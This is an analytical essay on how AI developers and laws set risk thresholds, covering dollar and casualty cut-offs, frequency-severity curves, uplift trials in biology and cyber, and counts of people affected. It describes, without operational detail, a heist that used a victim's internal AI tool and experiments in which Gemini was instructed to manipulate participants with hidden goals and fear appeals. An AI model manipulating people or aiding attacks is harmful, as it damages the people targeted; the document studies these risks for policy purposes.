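The FBI blames the Binance theft on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, Greig (2026) cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that suspected North Korean hackers have stolen more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021. Even counted as one event, the whole campaign would come to less than 7% of OpenAI's dollar threshold. TraderTraitor's $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 was also above California's threshold, while its theft of nearly $300 million from KelpDAO this year was well below it.

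The amount lost depends on when someone measures it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the Binance money by 3 November. That leaves about $3.45 billion, still far above the statutory sum. Binance also used its reserves to repay customers, but this only moved the loss from the customers to the company. Timing could decide whether a smaller theft meets the threshold. If investigators recovered the same 45% of a $1.4 billion theft, the remaining loss would be about $770 million, below the statutory sum. The definition in SB 53 doesn't settle whether recovered money counts.

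Whether AI contributed enough is a separate question from the size of the loss. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. In September the hackers posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the exchange's wallets.

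Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not require an AI model. During the laundering, funds moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thinks this was ordinary automation under human supervision rather than an AI agent.

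The internal tool helped the hackers move from one computer to others, so a lawyer could argue that it materially contributed. But SB 53 also requires that the tool ran on a frontier model and that the model carried out the cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. People appear to have directed this attack throughout, so it probably falls outside the law's definition despite its size.

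OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader on this point. Its cyber category includes models that make attacks easier for human criminals, and its $1 billion example doesn't require the model to act alone, so a similar theft by hackers who relied heavily on an OpenAI model could count. Under the Preparedness Framework, a $6.3 billion theft is too small to count as severe harm, however much AI contributed.

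Neither money cut-off accounts for what the thieves do with the proceeds. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, points out that North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction programme. A financial crime may therefore lead to later deaths that nobody will count as part of the same incident.

### Severity without frequency

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, a guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, also uses a cut-off of 50 deaths but combines it with a frequency. Under one of its criteria, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

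Engineers show such risks on a frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic because the values range so widely. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses records from 1967 to 2001 to compare fatal railway accidents with those on roads and in the air.

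With the model available, the four invented capabilities together account for about 35 events a year that kill at least one person. Events that kill at least 20 people happen five times a year, those that kill at least 50 happen about once in 96 years, and those that kill at least five million happen once in 2,500 years. Without the model, events that kill at least 50 people happen about once in 455 years.

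A severity cut-off is one point on the horizontal axis and doesn't account for the height of the curve there. In this example, a cut-off of 50 deaths excludes every cyberattack and manipulation campaign, which together kill 130 people a year. It also doesn't show that the model makes events above the cut-off nearly five times as frequent.

The lack of a frequency limit matters when two risks are equally severe. Suppose one model would cause an attack that kills 60 people once every ten years, and another would cause the same attack once every 100,000 years. The first adds six expected deaths a year and the second adds 0.0006, but both attacks exceed SB 53's casualty cut-off by the same amount. Only the law's words "foreseeable and material" can distinguish the two risks, and the law doesn't attach a frequency to those words. OpenAI considers probability when it decides whether to accept a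 risk, but it doesn't publish a maximum acceptable frequency.

AI developers can't simply borrow the British figure. It applies to a single industrial site, and 2009 estimates put about 50 of the UK's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites above it. People use an AI model all over the world, so a limit for a model would need a different basis, perhaps a share of the risk society accepts from the whole industry.

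The form of the criterion is easier to borrow, and it could reconcile OpenAI's two casualty cut-offs by giving each its own maximum frequency. A regulator who draws a line across an F-N graph has to decide how much rarer a larger accident must be. On the simplest line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Stricter regulators use a steeper line, which might require it to be 100 times rarer. If 50 deaths were tolerable once in 5,000 years, the simplest line would allow 2,000 deaths once in 200,000 years. OpenAI's reason for its high bar, attention "commensurate with their magnitude", sounds much like the simplest line.

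OpenAI would have trouble showing that a model met either limit. The transport study could draw on 35 years of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks with AI, so a published frequency would rest largely on expert judgment, at least at first. Financial losses would also need a separate curve. A published frequency would still let outsiders see whether a company had left a risk without safeguards because the harm was too small or because it thought the event too unlikely.

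## Uplift: how much a model adds to an attacker's chances

Most thresholds for biological weapons are based on how much a model helps an attacker, rather than how severe the resulting event would be. By May 2025 six large AI companies had settled on nearly the same threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model meets this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

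The companies count a model's help only if it is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have to judge for themselves how much help that is. Two developers with identical trial results could still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold, because they compare the attacker's chances in different ways, make different assumptions about which tools the attacker would have without the model, or measure different kinds of success.

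### Relative and absolute uplift

Uplift can be measured as a ratio (relative uplift) or as a difference in percentage points (absolute uplift), and the two measures can rank the same threats in opposite orders. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a criminal's chance of breaking into a company's network from 40% to 60%. The weapon ranks first on relative uplift, because the novice's chance is multiplied by five and the criminal's by only 1.5. The break-in ranks first on absolute uplift, because the criminal's chance rises by 20 points and the novice's by only 0.4.

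The harm still depends on how many people try and how severe each success is. If 1,000 people attempt each crime, the model adds four weapons and 200 break-ins. The weapons then add more harm only if each is more than 50 times as harmful as a break-in.

Each measure can also miss a large increase in an attacker's chances. A chance can't exceed 100%, so relative uplift from a baseline of 40% can't exceed 2.5, and a developer that acted only on fivefold uplift would ignore a model that made every break-in succeed. If the developer instead acted only on a rise of at least ten percentage points, it would ignore a model that raised the novice's chance from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase.

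Developers usually test single steps rather than whole attacks, and uplift can compound across steps. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 60%. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing rises from about 1% to 7.8%, so a 1.5-fold uplift at each step becomes a 7.6-fold uplift overall. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next.

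A model may be unable to help with some steps. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get an attacker into a laboratory or provide dangerous materials. Suppose the project has a sixth step that only 1% of people get past, with or without the model. Relative uplift stays at 7.6 times, but absolute uplift falls from 6.8 percentage points to 0.07. A developer that reports only the ratio would leave out the protection this step provides.

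### The choice of baseline

Uplift can depend more on the baseline chosen for comparison than on the model. In the invented example below, an attacker with a new model has a 5% chance of success in every case, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1% | 5 times | 4 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 2% | 2.5 times | 3 points |
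| Best models that rivals offer today | 4% | 1.25 times | 1 point |

OpenAI measures uplift for known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons at a model that can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. There are few such specialists, perhaps hundreds. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that "otherwise" should mean a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google measures uplift in all its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI.

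Anthropic's threshold for known weapons no longer states a baseline. The version in force in May 2025 used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no initial expertise. At that time, Amazon and Meta compared their models with publicly available research and tools, a baseline that rises as those tools improve.

Measuring uplift against the tools available in a fixed year prevents what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". If public tools improve as fast as new models do, uplift over current tools stays flat while attackers become more capable. But the Forum thinks a fixed year may be too rigid in the long run, and considers the right baseline an open question.

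OpenAI's baseline and Google's sound similar but can produce different uplift figures, because biology has advanced without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and that standard kits have made laboratory work easier. Suppose such advances alone have raised the chance in the table from 1% to 1.5% since 2021. The new model then gives fivefold uplift over the tools of 2021, a figure that includes the effect of those advances, but only about 3.3-fold over today's world without generative AI.

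### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A developer that measures marginal risk uses the last row of the table, so its baseline rises with every capable model a rival releases. Suppose an attack starts with a 1% chance of success, and ten successive releases by various companies each raise that chance by 15% of its current value. The chance ends at about 4%, although no release added much more than half a percentage point. A company that acts only when its model raises the chance by 50% over the best rival model would never act. If it measured from the original 1%, it would act at the third release.

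The problem is starker when two models are equally capable. Suppose two companies each offer a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4%. If either company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other, so both companies can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together have added three percentage points.

Google uses both kinds of baseline, at different stages. Its baseline for judging whether a model has reached a misuse threshold excludes generative AI, so a rival's release has no effect on that judgment. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If rivals offer similar abilities with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also lower the recommended level of security for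 similar reasons.

A good argument for doing this is that a company's own decision changes only the marginal risk, and withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. A 2021 baseline would also eventually flag almost every new model, including many weaker than those already free.

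But the marginal-risk argument treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. A rival might add safeguards next month, or might have released its model only because it expected competition. A regulator who can set rules for every company at once also has no reason to treat any of their models as fixed. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to a single release decision, but the public and regulators need to know the total risk.

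Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to analyse the absolute risk that remains after the company's safeguards. (This is a total level of risk, unlike absolute uplift, which is a difference.) The company must say when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

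Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under this policy, defines absolute risk as the level the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This tests whether Anthropic's conduct would be safe as a general rule, but it doesn't estimate the actual total risk, which would be higher if other developers were less careful. The report also rates risks in words, so a reader who compared two such reports might not notice if the risk had doubled. It calls the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low but substantially uncertain.

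The rule also sets no maximum, so Anthropic could report a high absolute risk, obtain the extra approvals and continue. But the requirement makes it harder for a company to report a series of small increases in risk without mentioning the total.

### Trials of plans and answers

In a human uplift trial, the control group works without the model and usually has today's internet with AI tools blocked. This is close to Google's baseline but can only approximate OpenAI's, because a trial can't recreate the internet of 2021.

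The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven major developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, so the trial measured plan quality. Anthropic says that people using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

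*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier studies and puts the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stronger protections than Sonnet 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other tests contributed to these decisions, but in practice Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.53 times as too high to dismiss and 1.70 times as tolerable.

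A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to succeed. It could earn most of the points and still contain one mistake that makes the weapon fail, so the number of critical errors may be more informative than the score. The groups were also small enough for one or two unusually able people to shift an average. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

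An earlier experiment by the research organisation RAND, with models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference between teams with and without AI. If models of that period added nothing, Anthropic's 2023 baseline and Google's AI-free baseline would be almost the same for this kind of planning. But the experiment had only 15 teams, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a far larger trial. They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training and asked them to plan attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used a model from the start. Others wrote their plans without one on the first day, and some of them revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

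The researchers again measured plan quality, but this time they set a numerical threshold for "material" uplift. A gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Biological plans showed the least uplift, even though experts judged 19% of the biological samples they assessed to be expert-level instruction or better. So a model can give expert-level instruction without making a novice's plan much better.

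The ten-point rule, like any absolute rule, can also miss large relative increases when the baseline is low. Experts estimated the chance that each plan would cause mass casualties, and the lowest of their average estimates for biological plans made with the model was 2.6%. A ten-point rise to 2.6% is impossible, so even a tenfold increase from 0.26% would have counted as immaterial. Biological plans could show a material gain only on other measures, such as the accuracy of each step.

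The largest multiple in biology comes from a test of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 57 novices on problems from eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

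The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial like this can therefore understate how much a model could help someone who knows how to use it well or who trusts its answers.

### Trials of practical work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps in the laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked on five tasks that model the production of a virus. About half, chosen at random, had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Neither group received technical instruction from staff.

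The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The point estimates were therefore 0.79 for relative uplift and minus 1.4 percentage points for absolute uplift. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

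Other outcomes favoured the group with AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people got that far with AI than without it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

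Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 had the opposite problem. Its eight participants did surprisingly well whether or not they had Claude, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic saw no uplift, but a result from eight people doing fairly basic tasks is weak evidence either way.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable trial in cybersecurity, where researchers can measure success directly because breaking into a test network is a real break-in. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent, and the other had no AI.

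All 40 people got into the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with AI also broke into the internal part, compared with three of the 20 without it. The AI group found an average of 15.3 security weaknesses each, compared with an average of 5.6 for the others.

The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person with AI, but never reached the internal network. The agent alone therefore looks more dangerous than a typical person working with AI when measured by weaknesses found, but less dangerous when measured by how deep the attacker got.

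| Trial | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Plan quality | – | – | 2.53 times | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy of answers | – | – | 4.16 times | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Completion of three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues | Success at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 times | 13.5 points |
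| Yu and colleagues | Access to the outer network | 100% | 100% | 1 time | 0 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Weaknesses found per person | 5.6 | 15.3 | 2.7 times | – |
| Yu and colleagues | Access to the internal network | 15% | 65% | 4.3 times | 50 points |

The trial by Yu and colleagues alone gives multiples from 1 to 4.3, depending on the outcome measured, with the same people, model and network. If a company used these multiples to rank biology against cyber, the ranking would largely reflect which outcomes researchers chose to measure.

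Within biology, measured uplift appears to shrink as the task gets closer to physical work. The 2.53-fold, 4.16-fold and 1.42-fold results all come from trials with models of about the same generation, but the trials differed in too many other ways to prove the pattern. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat a better plan as a working weapon. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones could narrow the gap between uplift in planning and uplift in physical work, particularly if they make fewer of the errors that held novices back in the harder laboratory tasks.

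### From uplift to expected harm

If a model changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, the earlier formula for expected harm has a shorter form:

extra expected harm = (relative uplift − 1) × expected harm without the model

Anthropic uses this reasoning for sabotage by AI systems. If AI raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, it adds expected harm equal to about half of what existed without AI. This calculation requires an estimate of the expected harm without AI, which no uplift trial provides.

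Suppose novices attempt ten biological attacks a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. These invented figures give 1,000 expected deaths a year without the model. If the pooled estimate of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues applied to the whole attack, the model would add 420 expected deaths a year. The plausible range around that estimate runs from 260 fewer deaths a year to 1,620 more.

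That range is wide, but errors in the baseline could matter more. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success without the model, the same uplift would add 42 deaths a year, and if the chance were 1%, it would add 4,200. The estimate also depends heavily on whether uplift compounds across tasks. The 1.42 figure is for a typical task, and if an attack required three independent tasks in sequence, the total uplift would be about 2.9, which would add nearly 1,900 deaths a year.

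Applying the trial's absolute uplift to real attacks would greatly overestimate the harm. AI raised success at growing cells by 13.5 percentage points. Applied to ten attacks a year, that rise would add 135,000 expected deaths, but this calculation treats an attacker like a volunteer attempting one step in a well-stocked laboratory. Researchers choose tasks that some volunteers can finish, because a trial in which everyone fails can't show whether AI helps. Baseline success is therefore usually much higher in a trial than in a real attack. Relative uplift is easier to apply to real attacks, although a model may not help by the same factor with harder tasks.

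History is one source for the real baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' estimates for each kind of weapon with how often known past attempts had led to attacks. But such attempts are rare, and we can't learn from them how people would behave with tools that did not yet exist.

Another source is expert judgment, which Hong and colleagues were able to check. Before their results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The second prediction implied about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The forecasters may still have been right about relative uplift, because the ratio they implied, 2.25, lies within the trial's margin of error. Their clearest mistake was to overestimate how many people would succeed, and an analyst needs that number to turn a ratio into an estimate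 of deaths. An expert estimate of yearly risk should therefore include a wide range, with the assumed baseline stated separately from the assumed uplift.

A developer could also start with the extra harm it would tolerate and work out the uplift that would cause it. If it tolerated 100 extra expected deaths a year, and biological attacks by novices already caused 1,000, the limit would be an uplift of 1.1 times. If those attacks caused only ten, the limit would be 11 times. The limit also depends on who gets the help, since experts start from a higher baseline than novices.

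For cyberattacks, the limit would be far lower. In the system card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic put the direct cost of cyberattacks at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. California's SB 53 implies a price of $20 million per casualty, so 100 deaths are equivalent to $2 billion. A model would add that much harm by making cyberattacks 0.2% to 2% more frequent, if the average cost stayed the same. A trial with 40 people could not detect such a small change. A developer that waited for a clear multiple in both fields would therefore tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

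## The number of people affected

A model that helps criminals defraud bank customers may affect millions of people without killing anyone. A count of deaths leaves out that harm, and a measure of uplift covers only how much the model helps the criminals. Counting the people affected, meaning those who suffer rather than those who gain the ability to cause suffering, seems to include it, but "affected" can mean three things. People are exposed if the hazard reaches them, harmed if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and seriously harmed if the damage is grave, such as death or lasting injury.

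The earlier invented comparison of four capabilities measured exposure, the number of people an event reached. The table below adds figures for harm and serious harm, which are also invented.

| Extra people a year | A: known weapon | B: novel pathogen | C: cyberattack | D: manipulation | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 80 | 100,000 | 10 million | 20 million | D, C, B, A |
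| Harmed | 40 | 40,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | C, D, B, A |
| Seriously harmed | 24 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | B, C, D, A |

A different capability ranks first on each of the three counts. A cut-off of 300,000 people affected a year would include C and D if "affected" meant exposed, only C if it meant harmed, and no capability if it meant seriously harmed.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time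 and got 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These totals are rough. Such conversations are so rare that even a small error rate among all other users can produce more false positives than real cases. A detector that found 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 0.15% of users even if the true share were 0.06%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives. The categories also overlap, so the number of people in at least one of the three could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 3 million. The yearly total for suicidal planning could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people show signs of it every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week.

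Even a perfect count would show only how many people in distress were exposed to a chatbot that might respond badly. Many were presumably in distress before they opened it. If ChatGPT's user numbers rose by half and nothing else changed, the count would also rise by half, although the model would be no more dangerous. The chatbot may also have helped some of them, for instance by directing them to a crisis line.

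The number of people who received a bad response would be more informative. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and updated model cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the remaining rate. On a set of test conversations about suicide, 9% of the new model's responses fell short, compared with 23% for the previous version. We can't apply the 9% to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Experts also often disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

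To estimate harm from exposure, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Suppose ten in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average. Among 800 million users, that is 80,000 deaths. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 800 deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent 800. The number of conversations about suicide could be the same in both cases.

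Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't show how much harm a chatbot causes, because distress may lead people to use it more. OpenAI could run a better test by giving a safer version to randomly chosen users first. With users' consent, researchers could then link their accounts to medical records and compare the two groups. But a 1% change in suicides would be hard to distinguish from chance even if all 800 million users took part for a year. Researchers would probably have to study more common outcomes, such as hospital visits, or focus on users already in crisis. A court can examine one death closely, including the chat logs, and conclude that the chatbot contributed, but this doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

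### Harm spread over many incidents

The 800 extra deaths in the example would be 16 times California's cut-off of 50 casualties. They still wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws require the casualties to come from a single incident, and each suicide would be a separate incident. Most would probably also fail to meet the laws' conditions on how the model contributed.

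The single-incident clause has practical advantages. An incident has a date, so a company can report it and an investigator can trace its causes. Gluck notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, deadlines that would make little sense for a slow rise in a national death rate. Some incidents far below the 50-person cut-off are reportable, such as a loss of control over a model that causes one death. Other laws, such as product liability law, deal with scattered injuries.

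It can be unclear when many small losses make up one incident. Suppose an AI agent, acting without oversight, tricks 100,000 people out of $20,000 each. If the whole campaign counts as one incident, the $2 billion loss is twice the $1 billion cut-off, but if each fraud counts separately, every loss is far below it.

The EU's AI Act, which has no such clause, defines systemic risk partly by a model's "reach" and includes negative effects on society as a whole that can spread at scale. The European Commission must consider criteria listed in an annex when it decides whether to class a model as posing systemic risk, including the number of registered end-users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

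These are all measures of exposure. A model available to 10,000 European businesses meets the presumption regardless of how many people it harms. That is reasonable for criteria that help to decide which models need close examination, because a regulator can count exposure before any harm occurs. Exposure would be a poor basis for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, since it would rank a harmless, popular translation tool as more dangerous than a little-used model that could design pathogens.

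### Manipulation

Manipulation is especially hard to measure by the number of people affected, because a campaign can reach millions, change most of them slightly or not at all, and cause no medically detectable injury. OpenAI and Google have taken opposite approaches to manipulation.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical explanation, that persuasion fails the last criterion. It may also fail the severity criterion, because believing a false story doesn't kill or gravely injure a voter, or necessarily make them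 poorer.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that let people check where an image or video came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it would itself set rules for how its models behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Its later Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, but says that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing before release.

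OpenAI gives fairly good reasons for this position but no measurements. The effect of an influence operation depends on its accounts, audience and timing, which a developer can't observe before release. An unnamed safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) agreed that persuasion is difficult to evaluate in advance and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

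But monitoring begins only once people are exposed. OpenAI can see a user generate 1,000 political messages, but it can't easily see how many people read them elsewhere or what those readers did. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the change ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. A small average effect can hide such cases. A campaign that reaches 20 million people and leaves 99.9% of them unmoved could still seriously harm the other 20,000.

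Google moved in the other direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google describes the level as exploratory.

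Google's evidence comes from nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some then read cards with one-sided information, while others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in half of the chat groups and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

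On public policy, people who chatted with the model were more likely than people who read the cards to change or strengthen their views, and more willing to sign a petition. On investments, they were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. The effects were weakest on health, where the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a developer can't safely use results from one population to estimate how many people a campaign would affect in another.

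In the policy studies, the manipulative instructions raised the share of responses with manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. How often a model tries to manipulate people is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will sway.

Which of those two counts to use depends on how harm is defined. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which requires a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. If process harm counts, everyone a manipulative message reaches has been harmed, so the number exposed equals the number harmed. If only outcome harm counts, the number harmed is usually much smaller. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the framework focuses on outcomes. The AI Act's ban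 on manipulative techniques also focuses on outcomes, since it applies only where the techniques cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

The experiments measured neither kind of outcome directly. A participant who changed their mind after hearing a good argument counted the same as one who gave in to fear, and the stakes were a few dollars. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

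Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it had not reached the manipulation threshold. Because Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI, the lack of improvement over earlier models isn't enough to show that a model is below the threshold. Google's conclusion seems to depend on how much harm the extra persuasion would do, which experiments with small bonuses can't measure.

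Google still assessed manipulation separately in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), and xAI also assessed it in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). But having a threshold doesn't make a company's model more cautious before it reaches that threshold. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in their tests. OpenAI's GPT models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no persuasion threshold.

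### Whether small harms add up

Suppose Google found that a model left 20 million people slightly worse off. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether harm like this is as bad as killing 50 people.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because we have to justify our choice to each person separately and no viewer has a complaint that comes close to Jones's. The viewers' combined annoyance may be enormous, but no single person experiences all of it. Scanlon lets numbers count when the harms are comparable, so he would save two lives rather than one.

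Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches can outweigh a death. One death seems less bad than some large number of people losing their limbs, which in turn seems less bad than a still larger number suffering slightly lesser injuries. Small steps like these eventually lead to headaches. Anyone who accepts each step and agrees that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next has to accept the conclusion. Norcross adds that people already act on something like it, since most of us tolerate a higher speed limit for convenience even though a lower one would save lives.

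Larry Temkin finds the steps plausible and the conclusion hard to believe. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he takes seriously the possibility that one outcome could be worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, without the first being worse than the third. If so, no single scale could rank every harm, and a developer's ranking might depend on which pairs it compared.

Even if Norcross is right, it matters how many people each step requires. Suppose there are ten steps from a death to a headache, and each requires ten times as many people as the last. One death then equals ten billion headaches, which is more than the world's population. If each step requires only five times as many people, one death equals about 10 million headaches, or one for every 80 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. Two companies could therefore accept Norcross's argument and still disagree about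 whether any real product causes enough slight harm to matter.

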